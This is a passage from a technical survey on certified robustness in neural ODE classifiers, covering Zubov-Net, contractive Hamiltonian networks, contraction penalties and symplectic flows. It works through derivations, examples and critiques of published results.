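In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) attribute the limits of earlier methods to a mismatch between basins of attraction and the regions that the output layer assigns to each class. Their network, Zubov-Net, uses Lyapunov functions as the output layer. Each class has an equilibrium $c_i$ and a learned function $W_i$ that is zero at $c_i$ and positive elsewhere. The network predicts the class with the smallest $W_i$ at the final state.

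The method takes its name from Zubov's theorem. Under suitable conditions on $W$, the set where $W < 1$ is exactly the basin of an equilibrium if

$$\dot W = -\Phi(h)\,(1 - W),$$

where $\Phi$ is positive away from the equilibrium. Training penalises the squared difference between the two sides, which should make the region chosen for each class agree with the true basin. Another penalty pushes the regions of different classes apart.

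If the difference were zero everywhere, an image with initial state $h(0)$ and correct class $y$ would have the radius

$$\frac{1 - W_y(h(0))}{L_\phi L_W},$$

where $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of $W_y$. A smaller perturbation could not raise $W_y$ to 1, so the initial state would stay in the basin. Luo and colleagues call this a certified radius, but they compute neither constant and report no radii. In training, the penalty levels off near 0.03 instead of zero.

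The formula $W_i = 1 - e^{-V_i}$ creates a deeper problem. Each $V_i$ is the output of a network and therefore finite, so every $W_i$ is below 1 at every state, and the region of each class is the whole space. Two different equilibria cannot both attract every state, so the penalty can never reach zero with more than one class. Because $W_y$ is below 1 at every state, showing that it stays below 1 would not show that $y$ remains the predicted class.

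Most of the attacks on Zubov-Net used ten steps. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-18 again kept about 52% accuracy at both 8/255 and 16/255, while Zubov-Net kept 59.94% and 59.37% respectively. Luo and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 16/255, which reduced Zubov-Net's accuracy to 6.84%. Under the same attack, LyaNet, which trains with an exponential Lyapunov condition, kept 4.32%, and the best of three adversarially trained networks kept 25.13%. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES gave only slightly more, 25.81%.

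In one ablation, Luo and colleagues replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that lets $W$ fall faster. The average rate at which $W$ decreased along trajectories doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, but average accuracy over ten kinds of noise and attack fell from 65.72% to 64.33%. Stronger attraction brings the state to its equilibrium sooner, but it does not move the initial state further from the edge of the basin.

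## Contracting classifiers and the radii they certify

If the flow of a classifier is contracting, its weights and margins give a certified radius without any knowledge of equilibria or basins. Suppose that the flow contracts at rate $\rho$ for a time $T$, and let $w_j$ be the row of the output matrix $A_2$ that computes the logit of class $j$. The encoder multiplies the length of a perturbation by at most $\|A_1\|$ and the flow by at most $e^{-\rho T}$. The difference between the logits of $y$ and $j$ then changes by at most $\|w_y - w_j\|$ times what remains. The product of these three factors serves as $L_j$ in the earlier formula for the certified radius, which becomes

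$$r(x) = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{m_j\,e^{\rho T}}{\|w_y - w_j\|\,\|A_1\|}.$$

For example, an encoder norm of 2, a contraction rate of 0.5, $T = 1$, a weight difference of length 1.5 and a margin of 0.9 give a radius of 0.49. If the flow contracts only in a weighted norm, the radius must also be divided by the overshoot factor.

The weight difference $\|w_y - w_j\|$ is at most $\sqrt 2\,\|A_2\|$, which gives the general formula with $\sqrt 2K$ again. Published versions differ in this constant. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, divide the margin by $2K$, while *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) divides it by $\sqrt 2K$. Both are valid. Dividing by $2K$ covers the case where both logits move by the full $K\|\delta\|$, which cannot happen because the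 Euclidean length of the whole change is at most $K\|\delta\|$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats general $p$-norms with Hölder's inequality and obtains the constant $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This gives the earlier values of $\sqrt 2$ for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the infinity norm.

### Why contraction alone does not enlarge the radius

Stronger contraction does not necessarily enlarge the certified radius. It increases the factor $e^{\rho T}$, but it also shrinks the margin, which the classifier computes after the flow.

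Suppose the flow is $\dot x = -x$ with $T = 3$, followed by a linear output layer without biases. The flow multiplies every state by $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, so it brings any two images about 20 times closer together. It also makes every logit, and therefore every margin, about 20 times smaller. The two factors cancel in the formula for $r(x)$, so the radius is the same as it would be without the flow.

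Training makes the cancellation hard to see. If the flow shrinks the margin from 1 to 0.05, a two-class softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 51%. The optimiser can lower the loss by making the output weights 20 times larger, which restores both the original margin and the original Lipschitz constant.

The same limit applies to any classifier. Suppose that two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the difference between their two logits. This difference is $m$ at one image and $-m'$ at the other, so $m + m' \le LD$, or

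$$\frac{m}{L} + \frac{m'}{L} \le D.$$

The two certified radii add up to at most $D$, however small $L$ is. What counts is the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant.

A construction in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) shows how the exponential factor can mislead. It stacks $D$ convolutional blocks, each with an infinity-norm Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda < 1$, behind a front end with constant $L_{\text{front}}$. All logits except that of the target class are zero, and the target logit equals $\Gamma$ at a chosen image. The network is robust to pixel shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ if

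$$\Gamma > \|w\|_1\,L_{\text{front}}\,\lambda^D\,\varepsilon,$$

where $w$ holds the output weights of the target class. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ten blocks and all other constants equal to 1, this certifies shifts of nearly 1,024. The margin does not shrink with depth because the designer sets $\Gamma$ by hand. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the network gives every possible image the same class. Such a network is useful for testing verification software, which is its purpose, but a real classifier has to tell images apart.

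Contraction can still help, because the Lipschitz constant $L$ is a worst case over all pairs of states. An unconstrained flow may expand strongly far from the data, which leaves the certified radius well short of the true distance to the decision boundary. Limiting $L$ removes that shortfall, provided that training can still produce wide margins. In *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022) limit $L$ and train with a hinge loss, which penalises every competing class whose logit comes within a chosen margin of the correct one. With $L = 1$, a margin of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5. They found that demanding too large a margin lowers accuracy.

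### Contractive Hamiltonian neural ODEs

The model that Zakwan and colleagues proposed in 2022 guarantees contraction through a damping parameter. Its equation is

$$\dot\xi = (J - \gamma I)\Big(K^\top\sigma(K\xi + b) + (L^\top L + \kappa I)\,\xi\Big),$$

where training chooses $K$, $L$ and $b$, which may vary with time. The large bracket is the gradient of an energy. The fixed antisymmetric matrix $J$ moves the state along surfaces of constant energy, and the term $-\gamma I$ moves it downhill. Hamiltonian networks without damping keep only $J$.

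The Jacobian is $(J - \gamma I)M$, where

$$M = K^\top DK + L^\top L + \kappa I$$

and $D$ contains the activation slopes, which lie between 0 and $S$. All eigenvalues of $M$ lie between

$$c_1 = \min_t \lambda_{\min}(L^\top L) + \kappa \quad\text{and}\quad c_2 = \max_t\big(\lambda_{\max}(L^\top L) + S\,\lambda_{\max}(K^\top K)\big) + \kappa.$$

If $M$ were a multiple of the identity, the term with $J$ would only rotate displacements and any positive $\gamma$ would give contraction. Otherwise $JM$ is not antisymmetric and can stretch them. To see how much damping this requires, write $M = \beta I + X$ with $\beta = (c_1 + c_2)/2$. The remainder $X$ has norm at most $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha = (c_2 - c_1)/(c_2 + c_1)$. For any unit vector $v$,

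$$v^\top(J - \gamma I)Mv \le -\beta\gamma + \alpha\beta\sqrt{\gamma^2 + \|J\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side bounds the Euclidean logarithmic norm. It is negative when $\gamma > \alpha\|J\|/\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}$, so the more the eigenvalues of $M$ vary, the more damping the model needs. Zakwan and colleagues' condition adds a safety margin $\epsilon > 0$, small enough that $\alpha^2 + \epsilon < 1$:

$$\gamma \ge \|J\|\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2 + \epsilon}{1 - \alpha^2 - \epsilon}}.$$

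They prove that the final state then changes by at most $e^{-\rho T/2}$ times as much as the initial state, with

$$\rho = \frac{\epsilon\,\beta\,(\gamma^2 + \|J\|^2)}{\gamma}.$$

The contraction rate here is $\rho/2$, so $\rho/2$ replaces $\rho$ in the formula for the certified radius.

For $c_1 = 0.1$, $c_2 = 1.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\|J\| = 1$, we get $\alpha = 0.83$ and $\beta = 0.6$. The condition then requires $\gamma \approx 1.71$, which gives $\rho \approx 0.069$ and bounds distances at $T = 1$ by 0.97 times their initial values. Distances therefore cannot grow, but they are guaranteed to shrink only slightly. The estimate is nearly tight in two dimensions with $M = \mathrm{diag}(1.1, 0.1)$, where the logarithmic norm is $-0.0350$ and the theorem guarantees $-0.0344$. More damping increases the contraction rate. At $\gamma = 5$ the rate is at least 0.45, and distances shrink to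 at most 64% of their initial values by $T = 1$.

Their first theorem gives the contraction rate as $\epsilon$, which cannot be right in general. When $K = 0$ the equation is linear, and dividing $L^\top L + \kappa I$ by 100 slows every trajectory by a factor of 100 but leaves $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ unchanged. The rate $\rho/2$ does fall by a factor of 100, because it is proportional to $\beta$.

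Since $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the weights, Zakwan and colleagues recompute them after each training step and adjust $\gamma$. They have not proved that this procedure converges, but it converged in all their experiments, and stopping it early still leaves a contracting differential equation.

### Noise tests on MNIST

Zakwan and colleagues tested the model on MNIST with a convolutional input layer and a softmax output. They compared it with a residual network at three depths, adding Gaussian noise to the images or turning random pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy in percent.

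| Layers | Model | Clean | Gaussian, variance 0.05 | Gaussian, variance 0.2 | 20% of pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.01 | 63.00 | 52.56 | 42.02 |
| 4 | Contractive | 92.38 | 81.30 | 77.69 | 63.84 |
| 8 | Residual | 97.28 | 32.99 | 30.56 | 28.11 |
| 8 | Contractive | 89.01 | 86.33 | 81.85 | 72.18 |
| 12 | Residual | 96.86 | 39.13 | 34.04 | 29.80 |
| 12 | Contractive | 89.76 | 85.68 | 80.97 | 72.82 |

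The contractive model loses 5 to 8 points on clean images and gains 25 to 51 points under the stronger Gaussian noise. An undamped Hamiltonian network is a closer comparison because it has a similar structure. Its accuracy under that noise was 26.65%, 49.88% and 23.53% at the three depths. These irregular changes suggest that results vary considerably between training runs. Each figure is an average over ten noisy copies of the test set, but the table doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs.

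These figures are not certified accuracies. The *certified accuracy* at $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. *LiST* explains that this is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under random noise is a looser upper bound than accuracy under attack, since random noise rarely points in a damaging direction.

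The gap can be very large in high dimensions. Gaussian noise of variance 0.2 on 784 pixels has a typical length of 12.5, but its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.45. If every image lay 0.45 from a flat decision boundary, this noise would push only 16% of images across. A perturbation just longer than 0.45, in the right direction, would push all of them across.

In a toy problem with six training points in the plane, Zakwan and colleagues computed the largest radius for which no part of the disc around any point changes class. It was 0.7 for the contractive model and 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE. They found these values by following the discs through the trained flows, not by using the bound $e^{-\rho T/2}$.

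### Penalties that promote contraction

The Hamiltonian form is restrictive, and Zakwan and colleagues proposed a more flexible method in 2025. They add a penalty to the training loss of a general neural ODE. For a Jacobian $Df$, let

$$\Gamma(x) = -\rho I - \big(Df(x) + Df(x)^\top\big).$$

If the eigenvalues of $\Gamma(x)$ are all positive at every state, the flow is contracting. The penalty evaluates $\Gamma$ at the states that the training images pass through and sums the magnitude of the smallest eigenvalue wherever it is negative. As noted earlier, the condition guarantees a rate of $\rho/2$, not $\rho$. With the paper's settings of $\rho = 2$ and $T = 0.1$, the guaranteed contraction factor is $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ instead of $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$.

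Computing Jacobians for every image is expensive. For $\dot x = \sigma(Wx + b)$ with activation slopes between $s_1$ and $s_2$, Zakwan and colleagues derive a condition on the weights alone. The Jacobian is $DW$, so $\Gamma$ has the diagonal entries $-\rho - 2d_iW_{ii}$ and the off-diagonal entries $-(d_iW_{ij} + d_jW_{ji})$. By the disc argument used for SODEF, known as Gershgorin's theorem, $\Gamma$ has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the rest of its row. The least favourable slopes are $s_1$ on the diagonal and $s_2$ everywhere else. So it is enough that every $W_{ii}$ is negative and

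$$2s_1|W_{ii}| > \rho + s_2\sum_{j \ne i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big).$$

This condition cannot hold if $s_1 = 0$, because the left-hand side would then be zero. Other methods than Gershgorin's theorem face the same obstacle. If a ReLU network has no leak term and all its neurons are inactive, the velocity is constant and the distance between neighbouring states does not change, so no norm can show strict contraction there. Zakwan and colleagues use a smooth leaky ReLU whose slopes lie between 0.1 and 1.

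Even so, the Gershgorin condition is demanding: with $\rho = 2$, it requires $|W_{ii}| > 10$ for a neuron with no connections to others. It also uses neuron $i$'s smallest slope in one term and its largest in another, although both terms contain the same $d_i$. The infinity-norm test described earlier avoids this. If the absolute off-diagonal weights sum to $R$ in every row and every column, that test requires only $|W_{ii}| > R$, while the Gershgorin condition requires more than $10R$.

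In a convolutional layer, $W_{ii}$ is the central weight of the filter from a channel to itself, and sums of absolute filter weights bound the row and column sums. The penalty can therefore be computed from the filters without forming the large matrix $W$. The accuracies below are percentages, given as means and standard deviations over ten training runs. FashionMNIST consists of small images of clothing.

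| Test images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 45 ± 21 | 79 ± 8 |
| MNIST, PGD, shifts up to 0.01 | 91 ± 3 | 95 ± 0.4 |
| MNIST, PGD, shifts up to 0.03 | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 |
| FashionMNIST, clean | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| FashionMNIST, PGD, shifts up to 0.03 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

The gains come with no loss of clean accuracy and are large compared with the spread in accuracy under attack. There is also no sign of gradient masking, since attacking the penalised network directly was more effective than transferring an attack from an unpenalised one. On MNIST at 0.03, the penalised network was 64.9% accurate under the direct attack and 89.3% accurate under the transferred PGD attack.

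It is less clear that contraction explains the improvement. Changing $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15 hardly affected accuracy on clean, noisy or attacked MNIST images. If the networks satisfied the condition, the guaranteed contraction factor at $T = 0.1$ would fall from 0.995 to 0.47. The lack of effect fits the earlier argument that uniform shrinking leaves the radius unchanged, but the trained networks may also not have satisfied the condition.

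A penalty gives no certificate because training balances it against the classification loss and may leave some of the inequalities violated. Even a Jacobian penalty of zero guarantees them only at the sampled states, and a perturbed image follows a different trajectory. The weight condition is more useful because it covers all states. Anyone can check it after training, and if it holds in every row, the flow is contracting. Zakwan and colleagues report no such check. A certificate for the whole classifier would also need the norms of the convolutional encoder and the output layer, which the penalty does not restrict.

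### Limiting growth without requiring contraction

Since the radius depends on a ratio, a flow that expands slightly may certify more than a contracting one if it allows wider margins. This is the approach of De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*. They train a classifier normally, then look for the smallest change to the flow's weight matrix $A$ that lowers the worst-case logarithmic norm to a target $\delta$:

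$$\max_D \mu_2\big(D(A + \Delta)\big) = \delta.$$

An inner loop finds the best direction for $\Delta$ at a fixed size, and an outer loop adjusts the size until the condition holds. The method then fixes the new matrix and retrains the other parameters, keeping the encoder norm at its earlier value and the output norm at 1. At $T = 1$, the Lipschitz constant of the whole classifier is at most $e^\delta\|A_1\|$.

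On MNIST, this model was 97.72% accurate on clean images and 83.71% accurate under FGSM with shifts of 0.06. A non-expansive neural ODE, $\dot x = -A^\top\sigma(Ax + b)$, scored 90.20% and 74.51%. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where this model scored 76.23% on clean images and 47.27% at a shift of 0.006, and the non-expansive one scored 75.15% and 41.03%. These results support allowing some expansion, but the comparison favours the new method because De Marinis and colleagues selected $\delta$ separately for each attack size. The figures at different sizes may therefore come from different networks. The attacks also took only one step.

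A certificate based on this bound would also need care, because 64 neurons give $2^{64}$ corner combinations of slopes, and a numerical search that misses the worst one returns too small a bound. A single matrix inequality of the kind described earlier would avoid this risk.

*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) limits the vector field's ordinary Lipschitz constant instead. The network uses orthogonal convolutions, which preserve Euclidean length. These come from the Cayley transform $Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$, which turns any antisymmetric matrix $A$ into an orthogonal one. If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, the vector field has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and Grönwall's inequality bounds the flow map's constant by $e^T$, or about 2.7 at $T = 1$. For comparison, the logarithmic-norm bound for the unconstrained MNIST flow discussed earlier was 104.6.

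Purohit relates the method to contraction theory, but Grönwall's bound is never below 1, so it cannot prove contraction. The measured benefit was also small. Under PGD on MNIST, the method had 67.86% accuracy at a shift of 0.2, compared with 64.89% for an ordinary neural ODE, but 11.56% at 0.3, compared with 13.02%. Purohit acknowledges that the method does not clearly outperform TisODE and is the slowest of those tested. The method's $e^T$ bound could still be used with the norms of the other layers to compute a certified radius, but Purohit reports only accuracy under noise and attack.

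### From the differential equation to the layers

The contraction guarantees above apply to exact solutions, but a classifier approximates them with a finite number of numerical steps. For $\dot x = -x$, an Euler step of length $h$ multiplies distances by $|1 - h|$. Ehrhardt and colleagues use this example to show that the step can expand distances when $h > 2$, although the exact flow always shrinks them. Rotation is worse, as the SONet results suggested, because every Euler step expands distances by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$, however small $h$ is.

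A general limit on the step follows from two properties of the vector field. Suppose that it contracts at rate $c$ in the Euclidean norm and has Lipschitz constant $\ell$. If $v$ is the difference between two states and $\Delta f$ the difference between their velocities, then

$$\|v + h\Delta f\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2h\,v\cdot\Delta f + h^2\|\Delta f\|^2 \le (1 - 2hc + h^2\ell^2)\,\|v\|^2.$$

The step does not expand distances if $h \le 2c/\ell^2$. In the worked Hamiltonian example, $c = 0.035$ and $\ell = 2.18$, so the limit is 0.015, and a run to $T = 1$ needs 68 steps. This limit is cautious, since a direct calculation for the constant matrix $M = \mathrm{diag}(1.1, 0.1)$ gives a limit of 0.16.

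The settings of the MNIST experiment are harder to reconcile with contraction. Zakwan and colleagues used Euler steps of 0.1, with $L = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.0004$, so $c_1 = 0.0004$. If the largest weight term $S\lambda_{\max}(K^\top K)$ is 1, the damping condition requires $\gamma \approx 25$. Where $M$ is close to the identity, one Euler step then multiplies a displacement by approximately

$$(1 - 2.5)I + 0.1J,$$

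which stretches it by a factor of 1.5. The exact flow would shrink it to 8% of its length over the same time. Four such steps could magnify a perturbation fivefold. The differential equation is contracting, but its proof does not carry over to the network that runs. Zakwan and colleagues leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

Gradient flows have a much simpler limit. Consider the layer

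$$x \mapsto x - hA^\top\sigma(Ax + b)$$

with activation slopes in $[0, 1]$. Its Jacobian $I - hA^\top DA$ is symmetric, with eigenvalues between $1 - h\|A\|^2$ and 1. None of them exceeds 1 in absolute value if

$$h \le \frac{2}{\|A\|^2}.$$

Celledoni and colleagues use this limit to build networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. An ordinary residual layer $x + \sigma(Ax + b)$ can double distances even when $\|A\| = 1$, so ten layers can multiply them by 1,024. In *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023), Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues give this exponential growth as the reason for replacing ordinary residual layers with discretised gradient flows.

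Ehrhardt and colleagues enforce the limit during training by dividing $T$ into enough steps after every weight update. They estimate $\|A\|$ with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $A^\top A$, and perform one iteration per batch. These estimates approach $\|A\|$ from below, so a certificate needs a separate upper bound on $\|A\|$ after training.

The gradient-flow layer does not expand distances, but it need not shrink them, since the eigenvalue 1 remains wherever neurons are inactive. If every slope is at least $a > 0$ and the weight matrix is orthogonal, the layer does contract, and this leaves room for an expanding layer after it. Celledoni and colleagues alternate the two types. For contracting and expanding steps of lengths $h_1$ and $h_2$, their condition for a combined Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is

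$$(1 + h_2)\sqrt{1 - 2ah_1 + h_1^2} \le 1.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $h_1 = 0.5$, the square root is 0.87 and the expanding step can be at most 0.15 long. Splitting both steps in half and alternating them raises the limit on the total length of the expanding steps to 0.22. The estimate is stricter than necessary because it ignores the symmetry of the Jacobian. The eigenvalues of the contracting step lie between 0.5 and 0.75, so its true constant is at most 0.75, and an expanding step of 0.33 would be safe.

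On a two-dimensional classification task, networks that alternated the two kinds of layer needed less integration time than networks with only contracting layers. Over 100 training runs, the median total integration time was 1.84 with alternation and 19.82 without it, at median accuracies of 98% and 97.33%. For CIFAR-10, Celledoni and colleagues encouraged orthogonality with a penalty, so the weights are only approximately orthogonal. As with the contraction penalties, a proof would have to use the trained weights' actual singular values.

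### Published certified radii

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) builds large classifiers from gradient-flow layers, which it calls "convex potential layers", and reports certified accuracy on several datasets. Its proof applies directly to the discrete layers, so the guarantee holds for the network itself without a separate bound on discretization error.

The literature of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no comparable results for contracting neural ODEs. The closest recent example is the contracting convolutional construction for testing verifiers, a discrete network with a margin chosen by hand. De Marinis and colleagues give a Lipschitz bound for a complete neural ODE classifier. Dividing each image's logit margin by $\sqrt 2\,e^\delta\|A_1\|$ would give a certified radius for the exact flow, but their tables list only accuracy under attack.

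## Hamiltonian and antisymmetric networks

The contractive Hamiltonian model adds damping to an older family of networks that has little or none. That family was designed for training very deep networks, where contraction is a drawback.

Let $M$ be the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the state at an earlier layer, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the final state. By the chain rule, the gradient at the earlier layer is $M^\top g$. This gradient vanishes when $M$ is tiny, so the early layers hardly learn, and explodes when $M$ is huge, which makes training unstable. Because $M$ also determines how perturbations travel forwards, a strongly contracting flow makes gradients vanish along with perturbations.

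### Antisymmetric layers

Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, aimed for Jacobians whose eigenvalues have real parts close to zero, so that signals would neither grow nor fade. Their simplest layer is

$$y_{j+1} = y_j + h\,\sigma\Big(\tfrac12\big(K_j - K_j^\top - \gamma I\big)y_j + b_j\Big).$$

The matrix $K_j - K_j^\top$ is antisymmetric, so its eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and $\gamma \ge 0$ adds a little damping. Haber and Ruthotto remark that a small $\gamma$ might help against noise, while a large one would wipe out differences that the classifier needs. A second design splits the state into two halves that drive each other:

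$$\dot y = \sigma(Kz + b), \qquad \dot z = -\sigma(K^\top y + b).$$

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AntisymmetricRNN*, applied the idea to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element $x_t$ at a time and have to remember early elements:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \varepsilon\tanh\big((W - W^\top - \gamma I)h_{t-1} + Vx_t + b\big).$$

They argue that $M$ keeps roughly the same size if the Jacobian has imaginary eigenvalues and changes slowly. They add the damping $\gamma$ because forward Euler steps spiral outwards without it, as in a pure rotation.

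One two-dimensional example uses a step size of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, damping of $\gamma = 0.15$ and eigenvalues that are $\pm 2i$ before damping. The damping lowers the growth near the origin from 2% to 0.5% per step, and stopping the growth would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.20. *Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2019) reports that no rule exists for choosing $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, although learning is very sensitive to both.

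Without damping, the differential equation $\dot x = \sigma(Ax + b)$ with antisymmetric $A$ cannot contract in any fixed norm, because its flow preserves volume and a map that shrank every distance would also shrink volume. The Jacobian of the right-hand side is $DA$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes $d_i$. Its trace is $\sum_i d_ia_{ii} = 0$ because an antisymmetric matrix has a zero diagonal. The determinant of the flow map's Jacobian starts at 1 and changes at a rate equal to this trace times the determinant, so it stays at 1.

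### What a conserved energy proves

A Hamiltonian system has an even number of coordinates and an energy function $H$, the *Hamiltonian*, that determines the velocity:

$$\dot x = J\nabla H(x), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ -I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $J$ is antisymmetric, $\dot H = \nabla H^\top J\nabla H = 0$, so the energy never changes along a trajectory. Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, build the energy from an antiderivative $\tilde\sigma$ of the activation function:

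$$H(x) = \sum_i \tilde\sigma\big((Kx + b)_i\big), \qquad \dot x = JK^\top\sigma(Kx + b).$$

*A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (2021) notes that earlier "Hamiltonian-inspired" designs were proposed without a precise Hamiltonian. For the undamped antisymmetric network, the sum of $\tilde\sigma((Ax + b)_i)$ is a Hamiltonian, because its derivative along a trajectory is $\sigma^\top A\sigma = 0$. For two tanh neurons, this gives the conserved $\ln\cosh$ sum from the SONet example. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) derives that sum for any antisymmetric weight $\omega$.

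As with a Lyapunov function, a trajectory cannot leave the sublevel set in which it starts, so every trajectory stays bounded if all sublevel sets are bounded. In the tanh example with $\omega = 1$, a trajectory that starts at $(2, 0)$ stays within distance 2 of the origin.

This argument depends on the activation function. Haber and Ruthotto call their two-part system stable for every $K$, and they start it with $z = 0$. With one neuron in each half, $K = 1$, $b = 0$ and ReLU activations, the solution starting from $y = 1$, $z = 0$ is $y = 1$, $z = -t$. The state goes to infinity while the energy $\frac12\max(0,y)^2 + \frac12\max(0,z)^2$ stays at $\frac12$. This is possible because a ReLU energy is flat in some directions, so its sublevel sets are unbounded. Energy conservation also requires $K$ and $b$ to be constant. In a network with different weights in each layer, they change with time,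 and so does $H$.

Even when the states stay bounded, neighbouring trajectories can separate. In polar coordinates, consider

$$\dot r = 0, \qquad \dot\theta = r.$$

This is a Hamiltonian system with energy $r^3/3$, up to the sign convention for $J$. Every trajectory circles the origin at a fixed radius, and outer trajectories turn faster. Two trajectories that start on the same ray at radii 1 and 1.1 are on opposite sides of the origin at $t = 10\pi \approx 31$, where they are 2.1 apart, 21 times their initial distance. With an initial gap of 0.01, they take ten times as long to reach opposite sides, and their distance grows by a factor of 201. Unlike in the damped spiral discussed earlier, the two states never converge.

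At radius $r$ and time $T$, a radial displacement of length 1 acquires a sideways component of length $rT$. The largest local stretching factor is therefore

$$s = \frac{rT + \sqrt{r^2T^2 + 4}}{2},$$

which for $r = 1$ is 1.6 at $T = 1$ and 10.1 at $T = 10$. Celledoni and colleagues call fields of this kind "sphere-preserving" and treat them separately from contractive ones. Haber and Ruthotto write that an antisymmetric tanh network in one of their examples preserves distances between features, but that is exact only for the linear rotation.

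Galimberti and colleagues find the same drift in the undamped tanh network from the SONet discussion. They show that $M$ can grow without limit as $T$ increases, and that slowing the whole flow only delays this growth. The example refutes the assumption, used by Chang and colleagues, that gradients stay under control as long as the state changes slowly.

### Why a symplectic flow cannot contract

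A Hamiltonian flow satisfies an identity that rules out contraction at any state. Let $M(t)$ be the Jacobian of the state at time $t$ with respect to the initial state.

1. Small displacements follow the linearised equation $\dot M = JSM$, where $S$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $H$ at the current state. $S$ is symmetric.
2. Since $J^\top J = I$ and $J^2 = -I$,
$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(M^\top JM\big) = M^\top SJ^\top JM + M^\top J^2SM = M^\top SM - M^\top SM = 0.$$
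3. At the start $M = I$, so $M^\top JM = J$ at all times. A matrix with this property is *symplectic*.
4. Rearranging gives $M^{-1} = J^{-1}M^\top J$. Multiplying by the orthogonal matrix $J$ or its inverse leaves singular values unchanged, so $M^{-1}$ has the same singular values as $M$. But the singular values of an inverse are the reciprocals of the original ones.

The singular values of $M$ therefore come in pairs $s$ and $1/s$. At least one of them is 1 or more, so the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the flow map is at least 1 for every $T$. The flow cannot be contracting in another norm either, because contraction would bound the largest singular value by $Ce^{-\lambda T}$, which eventually falls below 1 whatever the overshoot factor $C$. The proof also allows $H$ to change with time, so it covers networks whose weights vary from layer to layer.

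Galimberti and colleagues use the identity to argue that gradients cannot vanish at any depth. Taking norms gives $\|J\| \le \|M\|^2\|J\|$, hence $\|M\| \ge 1$. Contraction would require $\|M\| < 1$, so no network can have both properties. However, the bound applies only to the norm of the matrix, and a particular gradient may still shrink. In the polar example at $r = 1$ and $T = 10$, the singular values are 10.1 and 0.099, so a gradient in the least favourable direction shrinks to about a tenth of its size by the time it reaches the first layer.

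A Hamiltonian classifier can still have a certified radius if its expansion is limited. Suppose the activation slopes lie between 0 and $S_{\max}$. Galimberti and colleagues bound $\|M\|$ by $\sqrt n\,e^{QT}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $Q = \sqrt n\,S_{\max}\max\|K\|^2\|J\|$. The logarithmic norm gives a much tighter bound. The eigenvalues of $K^\top DK$ lie between 0 and $S_{\max}\|K\|^2$. If we subtract $\frac12S_{\max}\|K\|^2I$ from this matrix, as in the analysis of the damped model, the remainder can stretch distances at a rate of at most $\frac12S_{\max}\|K\|^2\|J\|$. With $n = 4$, $T = 1$ and all other constants equal to 1, the first bound is about 14.8 and the second is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$.

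### A symplectic step

Numerical steps do not automatically inherit the symplectic identity. The simplest method that does is *symplectic Euler*, which updates one half of the state and then uses the new values to update the other half. For the rotation $\dot q = p$, $\dot p = -q$, a step of length $h$ is

$$\hat q = q + hp, \qquad \hat p = p - h\hat q.$$

With $h = 0.5$, one step from $(q, p) = (1, 0)$ gives $\hat q = 1$ and then $\hat p = 0 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = -0.5$. A second step gives $(0.75, -0.875)$. The squared distance from the origin, which the exact flow keeps at 1, is 1.25 after one step and 1.33 after two. It then oscillates between 0.8 and 1.33 indefinitely, because the method exactly conserves $q^2 + hqp + p^2$. Ordinary Euler multiplies the squared distance by 1.25 at every step, so it reaches 87 after twenty steps.

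The matrix of the symplectic step is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The step's matrix has determinant 1, which in two dimensions is equivalent to being symplectic. Its singular values are 1.13 and 0.88, so the step preserves area but not distance, although the exact rotation preserves both. The conserved quantity limits the total stretching to a factor of 1.29 over any number of steps.

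Ehrhardt and colleagues give the corresponding network layer:

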